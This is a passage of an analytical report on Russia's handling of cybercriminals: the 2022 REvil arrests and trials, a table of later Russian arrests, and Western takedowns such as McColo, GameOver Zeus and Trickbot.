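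The theory is also hard to refute as the report applies it. On this reading, a gang that Russia leaves alone must be useful, a person it arrests was expendable, and an arrest soon followed by release was for show. A fair test would need an independent measure of a gang's usefulness, settled before anyone knew whether the police would act.

One item in the timeline supports the bribery explanation instead. In January 2025 Russia seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former Investigative Committee officer in a bribery case tied to the leaders of Infraud, a criminal forum. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the Russian authorities and embarrasses them. Recorded Future thinks criminals most likely pay the security services for protection and also do them favours.

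The evidence best supports a looser arrangement than a managed market. The Russian government mostly tolerates crimes against foreigners, some officials sell protection, and some intelligence officers sometimes ask hackers for help. Nershi and Grossman similarly describe Conti as independent criminals with "loose ties" to a state that occasionally asks them for favours. This doesn't require a central plan, although the leadership could presumably stop much of it.

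### Russia's answer

Russia denies protecting cybercriminals. It often ignores specific accusations. Its embassy in London, for example, did not respond to a request for comment on Evil Corp (Stars and Stripes, 2024). After meeting President Biden in Geneva on 16 June 2021, Vladimir Putin said that most of the world's cyberattacks came from the United States and that Russia was not among the leading sources. He also said that Russia had answered all 12 American requests about cyberattacks since the start of 2020 but had received no reply to 80 of its own.

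Putin's ranking and the World Cybercrime Index may not contradict each other, because he may have been counting attacking machines, while Bruce and colleagues asked where the criminals live. The figures for unanswered requests are harder to judge, because governments rarely publish such correspondence. A reply can also be useless, so a count of replies is weak evidence of whether either country helped.

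Russia also complains, with some basis, that Western governments ignore attacks on Russian companies. In 2022, members of Ukraine's government publicly called on hackers to join the country's cyber defence, and Ukraine's Western allies have shown little interest in prosecuting those who attacked Russian targets. Hacking on behalf of an invaded country is different from extorting a hospital for money, but Russia is not the only state whose attitude to hackers depends on whom they attack.

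By 2021 neither side had much reason to trust the other with information about suspects. Patel believed that the FSB had used American tips to find recruits. Russia had sentenced Mikhailov to 22 years in prison in 2019, after prosecutors accused him of passing classified information about a Russian businessman to the FBI. After that, an FSB officer who received an American request had a strong personal reason not to help, whatever he thought of the hacker.

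## Why did Russia arrest REvil members in 2022?

Despite this mistrust, in January 2022 the FSB raided suspected members of REvil, a large ransomware gang, and said it had acted on an American request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. Russian courts later convicted eight men, but for payment card crimes, not ransomware. The raids are the best-known case of Russia acting against a ransomware gang at another country's request.

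### Colonial Pipeline, JBS and Kaseya

REvil appeared in 2019, around the time an older gang called GandCrab announced its retirement. GandCrab boasted in its farewell message that "you can do evil and get off scot-free". Many security experts concluded that REvil was largely the same group under a new name, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). REvil supplied ransomware to affiliates and mostly targeted companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue and insurance that would pay a ransom.

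Three attacks in 2021 made ransomware an issue for presidents. In May, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and caused a regional fuel crisis. A few weeks later, REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meatpacking company. Over the weekend of 4 July, it broke into Kaseya, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. Fortune (2021) reported that the Kaseya attack affected as many as 1,500 businesses worldwide, although the White House said the damage appeared minimal.

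### The Geneva summit and the July call

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June, between the JBS and Kaseya attacks. Biden asked Putin to act against ransomware gangs in Russia and gave him a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that should be off limits, according to *Chapter 8. Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) from PIR Center, a Russian think tank. Putin denied that Russia was involved in the Colonial attack, but the two governments agreed to start consultations on cybersecurity, S&P Global (2021) reported.

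Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* lists REvil among three gangs that stopped extorting victims shortly before or after the summit. If REvil did pause for the summit, the pause was short, because it attacked Kaseya about two weeks after the meeting.

Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July and afterwards told reporters that he expected Russia to act if the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible. When a journalist asked whether the United States could attack the hackers' servers, he answered "Yes", according to the BBC's *Biden vows US action over Russian cyber-attacks*. The Kremlin said it had received no requests from the relevant US departments in the previous month. *Biden Tells Putin to 'Act' Against Ransomware Groups* (Smith, 2021), an AFP report, quotes an American official who said there had been "multiple, specific requests for action".

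Both statements could be true. By mid-July, experts from the two governments had met online four times and exchanged emails and phone calls, so the Americans could have made their requests in those exchanges. The Kremlin may have been counting only formal requests under the 1999 legal assistance treaty. PIR Center says cooperation under that treaty had been largely frozen for years but had resumed by September.

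### What the United States passed to Russia

Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser to Biden, led the American side of the expert group, and Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian side. The Americans wanted to concentrate on ransomware, while Russia wanted a broader agenda that included protecting military command systems, according to Shakirov's *Mutual Warning*. US intelligence agencies had to agree on what they could reveal about suspects. Russian investigators complained that they weren't getting everything they needed, and Khramov suspected that Washington mainly wanted to show American voters it had forced Russia to make arrests.

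The exchange of information between the United States and Russia produced results. An official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that the United States had given Russia information about people in Russia who had attacked American critical infrastructure. In October 2021, Neuberger described the information sharing as candid and direct, and said it was the reason for not inviting Russia to the first meetings of an international initiative against ransomware (Lokmat Times' *US has candid, direct information sharing with Russia on cybersecurity* (2021)).

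According to PIR Center, the American material helped Russia start acting against REvil, TrickBot and Evil Corp. But the only arrests PIR Center describes are of REvil members.

### The operation against REvil's servers

Foreign investigators acted against REvil before Russia did. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the FBI had infiltrated REvil's servers before the Kaseya attack but could not reveal it at the time. The FBI later released a free decryption key for victims who couldn't or didn't pay, and REvil never recovered.

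REvil briefly returned and then discovered that someone had compromised its server, according to *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (Dissent, 2024). Dissent, who runs the news site DataBreaches, had been in touch with two people involved in REvil and never heard from either again. The gang had shut down by the end of that autumn, before the FSB announced any arrests.

### The raids of 14 January 2022

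The FSB said US agencies had supplied information about REvil's leader and his role in ransomware attacks on foreign technology companies, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*. The FSB said it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 members of the gang in Moscow, St Petersburg and the Moscow, Leningrad and Lipetsk regions. It seized more than 426 million rubles (about $5.6 million), partly in cryptocurrency, along with $600,000, €500,000 and 20 luxury cars, according to Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022).

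The FSB may have arrested fewer than the 14 people cited in many news reports. It said it had searched the addresses of 14 members, but Meduza noted that it did not disclose how many people it had detained. Only eight men were tried.

The White House said one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Another gang, DarkSide, carried out that attack, so the suspect must have worked with both gangs, as Security Affairs' *One of the REvil members arrested by FSB was behind Colonial Pipeline* explains. None of the charges reported against the eight men concerned the pipeline.

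The FSB also claimed to have identified all of REvil's members, but if so, it left some important ones alone. In 2026 German police named Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old Russian from Krasnodar, as the head of both GandCrab and REvil, and Anatoly Kravchuk as a developer. Neither was among the eight. *German police unmask two suspects linked to REvil ransomware gang* (The Record) reports that investigators believe both men are in Russia. Germany's notice on the EU's most wanted list, *SHCHUKIN, DANIIL MAKSIMOVICH* (EU Most Wanted, 2026), accuses Shchukin and his accomplices of attacking hundreds of companies.

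Russia had reason to know about Shchukin well before 2026. American prosecutors named him in a February 2023 court filing about a cryptocurrency wallet that held more than $317,000. KrebsOnSecurity found photographs that appear to show him at a birthday party in Krasnodar that year. No court has convicted him, and KrebsOnSecurity found little to connect him to the forum accounts of "UNKNOWN", REvil's public representative. It is unclear whether he was the leader the Americans had identified to the FSB.

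### Why the charges concerned payment cards

Prosecutors charged all eight men under Article 187 of the Criminal Code, which covers the illegal circulation of means of payment, such as counterfeit or stolen card data. The offense carries a sentence of up to seven years, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang*. Prosecutors also charged two of the men, Daniil Puzyrevsky and Ruslan Khansvyarov, with creating or spreading malicious programs, the charge in the case most closely related to ransomware.

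The alleged thefts were tiny compared with REvil's attacks. SC Media reported in 2022, citing the newspaper Kommersant, that the case had narrowed to card fraud against two Mexican citizens living in the United States. ForkLog's *Media: REvil hacker case stalls*, citing the same newspaper, described the victims as US citizens.

Russian officials and a defence lawyer blamed the United States for the lack of progress, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022). They said it had stopped cooperating and had not supplied enough information. The US Department of Justice declined to comment, so this is only the Russian side. Without enough evidence about victims and losses, extortion would have been harder to prove.

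The later breakdown of the US-Russia channel may explain why prosecutors never added ransomware charges, but it can't explain why the case began with payment cards. The FSB was already accusing REvil's members of illegally circulating means of payment on 14 January 2022, when the channel was open and the White House was welcoming the arrests.

Prosecutors more likely chose the original charge because it was easier to prove. Investigators could look for card data on the computers they had seized, while a ransomware case would probably have needed logs and testimony from foreign companies. At the trial, defence lawyers asked the court to question the card owners, most of them Americans, and the court refused. The prosecutor argued that the case involved no damages and no claims from victims, according to a translated Kommersant report, Proteus Cyber's *The military court refused to accept the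 challenge*. The lawyers replied that some of the cards might already have expired or been blocked, and so would not count as means of payment. The defendants denied belonging to REvil.

### Who closed the channel

Russia and the United States agree that Washington ended the talks. They disagree about who was to blame.

In April 2022 Khramov said the White House had told Russia that it was unilaterally leaving the negotiations and closing the channel. He said that after the REvil operation Russia had proposed joint measures to protect critical infrastructure, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. Oleg Syromolotov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, later told TASS that Washington had given no explanation.

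A State Department spokesperson told the Russian news agency Sputnik that the ransomware channel was not active because Russia was waging a "brutal and unjustified war against Ukraine" (Adlam, *The US won't cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore*). In December 2025, Khramov said cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*, 2025).

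The United States thus gave up a channel that had recently led to arrests. It may have considered this a small loss, since sharing intelligence about hackers with the FSB during the invasion would have been risky, especially if the FSB might recruit them.

### The verdicts

The eight men first stood trial together in St Petersburg. A military court heard the case, possibly because one of them, Artem Zayets, was a retired warrant officer. The cases against four of the others were later separated and ended in a civilian court.

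| Defendant | Court and date | Sentence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artem Zayets | St Petersburg Garrison Military Court, 25 October 2024 | 4.5 years | Penal colony |
| Alexey Malozemov | Same | 5 years | Penal colony |
| Ruslan Khansvyarov | Same | 5.5 years | Penal colony |
| Daniil Puzyrevsky | Same | 6 years | Penal colony |
| Andrei Bessonov | Dzerzhinsky District Court, St Petersburg, 23 June 2025 | 5 years | Freed after the verdict |
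| Mikhail Golovachuk | Same | 5 years | Freed after the verdict |
| Roman Muromsky | Same | 5 years | Freed after the verdict |
| Dmitry Korotaev | Same | 5 years | Freed after the verdict |

Kommersant reported the first four prison sentences from the courtroom, and Dissent reproduced its report in translation. Greig's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* gives the same terms. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) covers the second verdict, in which the court also confiscated two BMWs, 51.8 million rubles and $497,000 from Bessonov, and a Mercedes from Korotaev.

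Recorded Future wrote in its 2025 report that REvil members had received suspended sentences, but the report's timeline correctly lists the four men sentenced in June 2025 as receiving time served. A suspended sentence would have kept them out of prison unless they broke its conditions, but they had already spent almost three and a half years in jail. Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony, so that time could cover a five-year sentence. With the same credit, even Puzyrevsky's six-year sentence would have ended by about August 2026.

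The United States punished one REvil affiliate much more severely. Police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, in Poland in October 2021. An American indictment accused him of the Kaseya attack, among others, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas*. He pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 a Texas court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution.

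Vasinskyi's sentence was more than twice as long as Puzyrevsky's, but Vasinskyi was convicted of ransomware attacks. Recorded Future treats the Russian sentences as evidence that hackers who leave Russians alone face little punishment. That may be true, but the defendants avoided longer sentences because of the charges prosecutors chose. Puzyrevsky's six years came close to the maximum for the card offence, so the judges were not especially lenient.

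### Cooperation, a signal or a sacrifice

There is decent evidence that Russia was genuinely cooperating. It acted after receiving American information, and it kept the men in jail after the channel closed. Dissent had expected Russia to drop the case once the United States lost interest, and couldn't understand what Russia gained by continuing. Russia would have had little reason to continue the case after the invasion if the arrests had been only a gesture to Washington.

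However, the convictions are weaker evidence of Russia's original motive than they seem, because the FSB had announced a great success and releasing the suspects would have been embarrassing. Russian courts also rarely acquit anyone. In 2025, Khramov cited the destruction of an international hacking group as an achievement of the joint work, so the case still had some diplomatic value.

Others saw the raids as a bargaining signal. Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine's border at the time, and many experts thought it was trying to reduce tensions, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reported that some observers said the arrests could have happened months earlier and now conveniently drew attention away from Ukraine. The White House official said that "in our mind" the arrests were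 unrelated to Ukraine, but declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives. The administration also had an interest in presenting the arrests as a success for Biden's diplomacy.

Dissent's account is some evidence that Russia could have acted sooner. One of her two REvil contacts told her that the FSB had questioned him for about two hours and let him go. This must have happened before the raids, because she lost touch with both contacts after the gang's brief return. If he was telling the truth, the FSB already knew about at least one person involved in REvil. But the bargaining theory rests almost entirely on the timing, and the delay could also have been ordinary police work. If the American evidence began to arrive around September, four months was not a long time to prepare searches in several regions.

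The third explanation is that Russia sacrificed a gang that was already finished, which fits its choice of target well. REvil had lost control of its servers, its victims had a free decryption key, and its alleged leader seems to have stayed free. Russia lost little by arresting the eight men, whereas acting against Evil Corp would have meant confronting people with friends in the FSB.

Even so, officials may have chosen REvil for some reason other than its being expendable. The FBI had been inside its servers and may have had better evidence about REvil than about the other two groups. Most likely, American pressure persuaded Russia to act, and Russia chose a group that was both easy to prosecute and expendable. Its plans for Ukraine may have affected the timing, but the arrests make sense without them.

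The raids came seven months after the Geneva summit and did not remove everyone who could use REvil's name or tools. Shakirov reports that by the summer of 2022, security experts had noticed the group attacking again on a smaller scale.

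## When else has Russia acted against its own cybercriminals?

Russian police arrested hackers before the REvil raids and have arrested more since. In most known cases, the suspects' crimes had affected Russians, or a foreign government had recently named the suspects or acted against their business. The longest sentences went to people whose crimes cost Russians money, although few of the recent cases have ended in a verdict.

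Russian authorities seldom explain why they acted when they did, so most of the triggers in this table are inferences.

| Date | Target | Agency | Apparent trigger | Were Russians harmed? | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 (verdicts) | Two hackers of the payment company RBS WorldPay | FSB | American request | Not the main victims | Theft | Suspended sentences |
| October 2013 | Dmitry Fedotov, author of the Blackhole exploit kit | Interior Ministry | Thefts from Russian bank accounts | Yes | Organised crime | 7 years |
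| 2016 | Lurk, a gang of bank thieves | FSB and Interior Ministry | Thefts from Russian banks | Yes | Organised crime and fraud | 14 years for the leader |
| February 2024 | Aleksandr Ermakov and Mikhail Shefel, over SugarLocker ransomware | Interior Ministry | Sanctions on Ermakov, or a private feud | Unclear | Malicious programs | Probation; compulsory psychiatric treatment |
| July and September 2024 | Fyodor Andreev of Trickbot; "Bio" of Conti | Not public | German wanted notice for Andreev | Unclear | Not public | Not public |
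| October 2024 | Cryptex and UAPS, alleged money launderers | Investigative Committee | US sanctions a week earlier | Unclear | Illegal banking and payment offences, among others | Nearly 100 detained; leader still in custody that December |
| November 2024 | Mikhail Matveev, ransomware affiliate | Interior Ministry | Unknown | Unclear | Malicious programs | Reportedly fined and bailed |
| March 2025 | Suspects linked to Mamont, banking malware | Interior Ministry | Thefts from Russians | Yes | Computer fraud | Pending when last reported |
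| April 2025 | Executives of the hoster Aeza | Police | Drug sales on the BlackSprut market | Yes, through drugs | Criminal group, drug trafficking | Pending when last reported |
| Late 2025 | Developers of Meduza Stealer | Interior Ministry | Hack of a Russian government body | Yes | Malicious programs | Pending when last reported |
| March 2026 | Alleged administrator of the LeakBase forum | Interior Ministry | US-European takedown that month | The forum banned Russian data | Trade in stolen data | Detained |
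| By April 2026 | Alexander Volosovik of Media Land | Not public | Possibly Western sanctions | Unclear | Illegal circulation of payment instruments | House arrest; later status unknown |
| November 2026 | "Vasya Grek" phishing group | Interior Ministry | Theft from a company in Russia | Yes | Theft, malicious programs | House arrest; travel restrictions |

### Crimes that reached Russians

Fedotov, known online as Paunch, rented out Blackhole, a toolkit that infected visitors to hacked websites with malware by attacking their browsers. Criminals in many countries used it, and some emptied Russian bank accounts. In 2016, a Russian court sentenced him to seven years in prison. The Lurk gang stole more than a billion rubles, mostly from Russian banks and companies. Its leader, Konstantin Kozlovsky, received a 14-year sentence in 2022.

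Several recent arrests also followed crimes inside Russia. One case involved Mamont, malware that steals money from Russians through their Android phones. Police also arrested the developers of Meduza Stealer, a password-stealing program unrelated to the news site Meduza, after it had been on sale for about two years. Hackread reported that those arrests came after a hack of a government body.

The newest case began in September 2025, when an accountant opened an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. Malware in the email gave attackers remote control of her computer, and they transferred more than 660,000 rubles (about $8,000) to accounts they controlled, according to the state news site Vesti. The Interior Ministry and Kaspersky traced the theft to a group using the name "Vasya Grek" (Vasya the Greek), which also attacked foreign companies. In November 2026 the ministry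 announced that the alleged organiser was under house arrest and two other suspects were under travel restrictions, Life.ru reported.

Police may suspect "Vasya Grek" of other thefts, but a loss of $8,000 was evidently enough to feature in a national announcement. This need not reflect a political decision, because a robbed Russian company complains to its local police, and a victim's complaint is what Gostev said was missing in the RBN case.

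### Aeza and the drug market

Russian authorities suspected the two founders and two employees of Aeza, the St Petersburg hoster that allegedly served ransomware gangs, of hosting BlackSprut, a large online drug market. Investigators searched Aeza's office on 1 April 2025, according to The Insider's *Moscow court arrests CEO of Aeza Group*. A Moscow court put one founder, Yuri Bozoyan, and the two employees in pre-trial detention. Police also arrested the other founder, Arseny Penzev. An undercover officer had bought just over four grams of the stimulant mephedrone, as Antoniuk reported in *Russia arrests CEO of tech company linked to Doppelgänger disinformation campaign*.

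Penzev denied knowing that BlackSprut used Aeza's servers. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) quotes him as saying that the market was a reseller's customer and that Aeza ended the contract after many reports from Spamhaus. His account is possible, since MaxiDed's records show that resellers do hide their customers from suppliers, but no court has given a verdict on it.

The case counts against the idea that political usefulness protects a hoster. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* says Aeza played a key role in hosting Doppelgänger, the pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign. Aeza's managers still went to jail, but the company survived. The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Aeza Group sanctioned by US for ransomware work* reports that, according to the US Treasury, part-owner Igor Knyazev was running it in the founders' absence. So anyone in the government who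 valued Aeza's services could have let the police arrest its founders and still kept access to its servers.

Drugs may not be the whole explanation for the arrests. BlackSprut advertised on an electronic billboard in Moscow in February 2023, and the authorities did not make the arrests until two years later. Aeza also annoyed the state in other ways. When Russia began slowing down YouTube in 2024, the company promoted VPN services that got around the restriction, and Penzev said he would treat opposition groups like any other customer. Vejnbender does not link this to the arrests, and the charges concern only drugs and a criminal group.

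Foreign pressure is a poor explanation for the arrests, because the United States sanctioned Aeza three months later. The arrests did little to stop BlackSprut, which had $1.85 billion in transactions between January and September 2025, according to Vejnbender.

### Arrests that followed foreign pressure

Russia arrested people for robbing foreigners long before the REvil case. In 2008 a gang broke into RBS WorldPay, an American payment company, and used counterfeit cards to take about $9 million from cash machines around the world. The FSB arrested one of the gang's leaders, Viktor Pleshchuk, after an American request. He and another member, Yevgeny Anikin, confessed and received suspended sentences. Recorded Future compares these sentences to the treatment of REvil, although the REvil defendants spent years in jail.

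The prosecution over SugarLocker, a short-lived ransomware program, ended in similarly mild punishments. Russian police arrested Ermakov soon after Australia sanctioned him for allegedly stealing the data of nearly 10 million Medibank customers. But according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the Russian case concerned SugarLocker, not Medibank. Ermakov received two years' probation. The court declared his business partner, Shefel, insane and ordered compulsory treatment.

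Shefel told KrebsOnSecurity that the case was instead revenge for his having reported his former boss's son to the police. He also admitted selling payment cards stolen from customers of the American retailers Target and Home Depot, for which Russia had never prosecuted him. His claim about revenge has no known support, but an arrest soon after sanctions may have a local cause.

In May 2024 German police named Andreev as a member of Trickbot, and two months later Russian media reported his arrest. Recorded Future found that Russian authorities had detained "Bio", a member of Conti, that September. The charges and outcomes in both cases are unknown. Still, the arrests show that gang members could be detained even though their leaders allegedly had friends in the intelligence services.

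The Cryptex case was much larger. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized infrastructure belonging to three services run by Sergei Ivanov, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex and the payment system UAPS. The United States accused the services of laundering more than $1 billion. About a week later, on 2 October, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case, in which Russian authorities detained nearly 100 people and seized about $16 million in rubles.

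Recorded Future argues that nobody could prepare raids on that scale in a week, so Russian investigators had probably been watching Ivanov for some time. That seems right, but they weren't necessarily holding the case until foreign pressure made it useful. They may have been building an ordinary illegal banking case and had to move early because the Western seizures had warned the suspects.

LeakBase is the best recent example of Russia acting against people who mainly harmed foreigners. This forum for stolen data had more than 147,000 registered users, and Europol said its rules prohibited selling or publishing data related to Russia. On 3 and 4 March 2026, agencies from 14 countries acted against the forum and some of its users, according to VPN Central's *LeakBase admin arrested in Russia after global takedown of stolen-data marketplace*. Later that month, Russian police detained a suspected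 administrator in the southern city of Taganrog.

By then, two foreign investigative firms had publicly linked the administrator's nickname to a 33-year-old from Taganrog. The forum had also come back online behind DDoS-Guard, a Russian company that The Hacker News (2026) calls a bulletproof hoster. Visitors to the revived site then found a seizure notice from the Interior Ministry. So Russia arrested a suspect and also shut down a service that other countries had failed to keep offline.

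It is unclear whether anyone asked Russia to detain LeakBase's alleged administrator. The Record's *Russia detains alleged admin of LeakBase cybercrime forum weeks after global crackdown* notes that Europol suspended cooperation with Russia in 2022. Russian police could have read the firms' public reports. They may also have had a domestic reason to act, since Russian data may have been for sale on the forum despite the rule against it.

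### Matveev and Volosovik

Matveev, known as Wazawaka, fits neither pattern well. The United States indicted him in May 2023, accused him of a cyberattack on the Washington, D.C., police, and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his capture or conviction. He mocked the charges by posting a picture of his wanted poster printed on a T-shirt. Russia charged him with a different offense 18 months after the U.S. indictment.

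Russian prosecutors said he had written malware in January 2024 and intended to use it to extort commercial organisations. The charge carries a fine or up to four years in prison, according to The Record's *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*. The charge apparently covers none of the attacks in the American indictment. Prosecutors didn't name him, but the news agency RIA Novosti did, citing anonymous sources.

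A security researcher who said he had contacted Matveev reported that Matveev had paid two fines, had a substantial amount of cryptocurrency confiscated and was out on bail. The Record could not verify this. KrebsOnSecurity quotes Intel 471's suggestion that officials in Kaliningrad, Russia's region on the Baltic, might be extorting a local criminal who has tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If so, that would support the bribery explanation for Russia's tolerance of hackers. But courts in many countries fine hackers and confiscate their money, so the reported payments don't show that anyone was corrupt.

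Volosovik's case matters more for the hosting trade because he supplied many gangs. The evidence for it is a court record dated 30 April 2026, which Intel 471 found after customers complained that his service was down. The record concerns an appeal against the house arrest ordered by a Moscow district court. The proceedings are about the illegal circulation of payment instruments and related financial fraud. The first of these was also the offence in the REvil convictions. Intel 471's description of the record does not mention renting servers to criminals.

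Nothing further has become public about his status or the outcome of his appeal. Britain, the United States and Australia had sanctioned him about five months before the court record, a much longer gap than in the Cryptex case. The payment charges suggest that investigators might have found him while following money inside Russia. Prosecutors unsealed the American indictment in July, after his arrest, so its publication can't have prompted the arrest.

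### What makes an arrest more likely

Twelve of the 13 entries in the table involve either clear harm in Russia or recent foreign action against at least one suspect. This pattern is weaker than it sounds, because Western governments name Russian hackers so often that many arrests would follow a foreign announcement by chance. Foreign pressure may make an arrest more likely, but it does not guarantee one, and many of the people named stay free. For example, Russia has taken no known action against Vitaly Kovalev, the alleged head of Trickbot, or Daniil Shchukin, the alleged head of REvil.

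Harm to Russians seems to matter more for punishment. Fedotov and Kozlovsky received long sentences, while the RBS WorldPay hackers and Ermakov avoided prison. But only these few cases have known outcomes, and the crimes differed in scale. Lurk was a large gang that stole repeatedly, while SugarLocker had barely begun operating.

Crimes against the state and drug trafficking can bring much harsher sentences. In 2025 a court in Kemerovo sentenced Andrey Smirnov, a hacker with pro-Ukrainian views, to 16 years for attacking Russian systems (The New Times, *In the Kemerovo region, a hacker was sentenced to 16 years*, 2025). He was convicted of treason as well as malware offences, which explains much of the difference. The head of Hydra, another online drug market, received a life sentence in December 2024 (Kowatek, *Russian court sentences kingpin of Hydra drug marketplace to life in prison*).

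It is harder to tell whether Russia spares people with intelligence value. Recorded Future suggests that Ivanov was expendable because he handled money and supplied no information. But someone who runs an exchange that moves money for many gangs knows who paid whom, and an intelligence service might very much want that information. It might also have wanted what Volosovik knew, since his servers carried his customers' traffic. Either the intelligence services did not value what these men knew, or they already had it, or their wishes did not decide the matter.

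That last possibility points to differences between agencies. The Interior Ministry or the police handled seven of the ten entries since February 2024, and the Investigative Committee handled Cryptex. The agency behind the other two is not public. As far as is known, the FSB led none of them, although it ran the REvil raids. This fits the view of some Conti members that the ordinary police were the ones to fear.

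These cases do not show open rivalry between the agencies. The Interior Ministry deals with everyday fraud and often publicises its arrests, so it would account for most of the known cases even if every agency agreed on policy. The FSB may also prefer to keep its cases quiet.

### Missing arrests and refused requests

The table leaves out many routine prosecutions of small-time fraudsters, and it depends on what journalists and threat-intelligence companies noticed. Recorded Future learned of some detentions of Conti members only from leaked Black Basta chats, and it thinks there were probably others. Quiet arrests could mean that Russia does more than outsiders believe, or equally that officials detain hackers to recruit them or take their money and then let them go.

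A bigger gap is that there is no public count of the requests Russia has refused. The table records only occasions when Russia acted. Half a dozen arrests would make Russia a slow but useful partner if other countries had asked for help with 20 suspects, but would be close to nothing if they had asked about 600. Putin's figures from 2021 don't fill the gap, because they covered Russia's replies and not its refusals.

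Even a complete count would be hard to interpret after cooperation broke down in 2022, because investigators who expect a refusal, or fear that Russia will warn the suspect, may not ask Russia for help at all. The number of refusals could then fall even as Russia became less helpful.

### Stricter policing or market discipline

Ten of the 13 entries date from 2024 or later, which suggests Russia is becoming stricter. The LeakBase case supports that reading because the victims were mainly foreign. So does Volosovik's house arrest, since he had worked for more than a decade without any known trouble from the Russian police. But threat-intelligence companies have also been watching more closely. Recorded Future's timeline starts in July 2024, while only a few famous earlier cases are still widely remembered.

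Recorded Future interprets the arrests as a way of keeping the cybercrime market in order. In October 2025 it predicted that over the next six to twelve months Russia would mostly act against money launderers and politically sensitive hosting providers, and would avoid decisive action against ransomware operators with intelligence value. The forecast has been fairly accurate. Known targets since then include malware developers, a forum administrator and a hosting provider, but no leader of a major ransomware gang. However, Russia had seldom arrested such leaders before, so the forecast was a safe one.

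The two readings differ most over what happens to the business after an arrest. A state that wanted to end the trade would shut down the servers and pursue the remaining staff. Russia's Interior Ministry put its notice on LeakBase, but Aeza was still operating eight months after its founders' arrest, and much of Volosovik's service stayed online after he was arrested. Neither hoster is known to have faced Russian charges for helping ransomware gangs.

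Russian police have become more active, but not much more useful to foreign victims. This need not be a deliberate plan to preserve the market, because police who want a conviction for drugs or payment fraud may have no reason to trace a hoster's ransomware customers, especially when the victims are abroad and their governments have stopped sending evidence. If Russia prosecuted Volosovik for renting servers to ransomware customers, that would be much better evidence of a change in policy than another arrest over payments.

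## What have other countries shut down without Russia's help?

Other countries have mostly attacked the parts of the criminal business that lie outside Russia. Since 2008, police, courts and private companies have taken thousands of servers offline this way. Most of these operations reduced crime for a few weeks or months. The effects lasted longer when an operation damaged something harder to replace than a server, such as the way infected computers found their instructions or the trust between a gang and its affiliates.

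### McColo and its upstream providers

The quickest way to take a hosting company offline is to persuade its upstream providers to disconnect it. The company's servers keep running, but outsiders can't reach them unless it has another connection.

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, depended on two such providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Its customers included the operators of several of the largest spam botnets, who used McColo's machines to control infected computers in homes and offices around the world. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, who had written about RBN a year earlier, showed the providers evidence of this, and both cut McColo off on 11 November without waiting for a court order.

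Estimates of the fall in worldwide spam ranged from about half to three-quarters. Postini, Google's mail-filtering service, measured a drop of about 70%, but by late March 2009 the amount of spam it measured had returned to its previous level.

The botnets had begun to recover within days. On 15 November McColo got back online through a reseller of the Swedish carrier TeliaSonera. The carrier soon ended the connection, but the operators of the Rustock botnet had already used it to direct infected computers to new control servers. Computers in another botnet, Srizbi, were programmed to calculate a list of new domain names to try if they lost contact with their servers. The security firm FireEye worked out the list and registered the names first, but stopped after about two weeks because of the cost. The criminals then registered the next names and regained control of the botnet.

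A few messages to two companies were enough to reduce spam for four months. But McColo was an easy target because it had few connections and its upstream providers were willing to act. A hoster that spreads its traffic over several carriers in different countries can lose one with little disruption.

### GameOver Zeus and Trickbot

To take over a botnet, defenders have to cut the operator's connection to the infected computers. They usually do this by seizing the control servers or domain names and redirecting the computers to a harmless machine called a sinkhole. The computers stay infected, but the criminals can no longer send them commands.

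GameOver Zeus, Evgeniy Bogachev's botnet, was harder to seize because the infected computers passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. In late May 2014 the FBI, European police and several security companies sent those computers false lists of other machines to contact, so that they reached only a sinkhole, a server the investigators controlled. An American court also gave the investigators control of the domain names that the malware would try as a fallback, except those ending in .ru. The registry for .ru names is in Russia, so the court ordered American internet providers to block them.

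Six weeks later the US Department of Justice reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active infected computers and that infections had fallen by 31%. Cryptolocker, the ransomware that the botnet distributed, had stopped working. Researchers found a new version of GameOver Zeus that July, but it never approached the size of the original. Other ransomware soon replaced Cryptolocker, and Bogachev remained free in Russia.

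The 2020 action against Trickbot had a shorter effect. According to press reports, the US military's Cyber Command sent the infected computers a false configuration file that cut them off from their servers. Microsoft then obtained an order from a Virginia court to disable servers at American hosting companies, and asked providers in other countries to help. By 18 October, Microsoft counted 120 of 128 known servers as disabled.

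Ten days later, American agencies warned hospitals of an imminent ransomware threat from criminals using Trickbot and a related program, BazarLoader. Trickbot was spreading widely again by early 2021. Its operators retired it themselves a year later.

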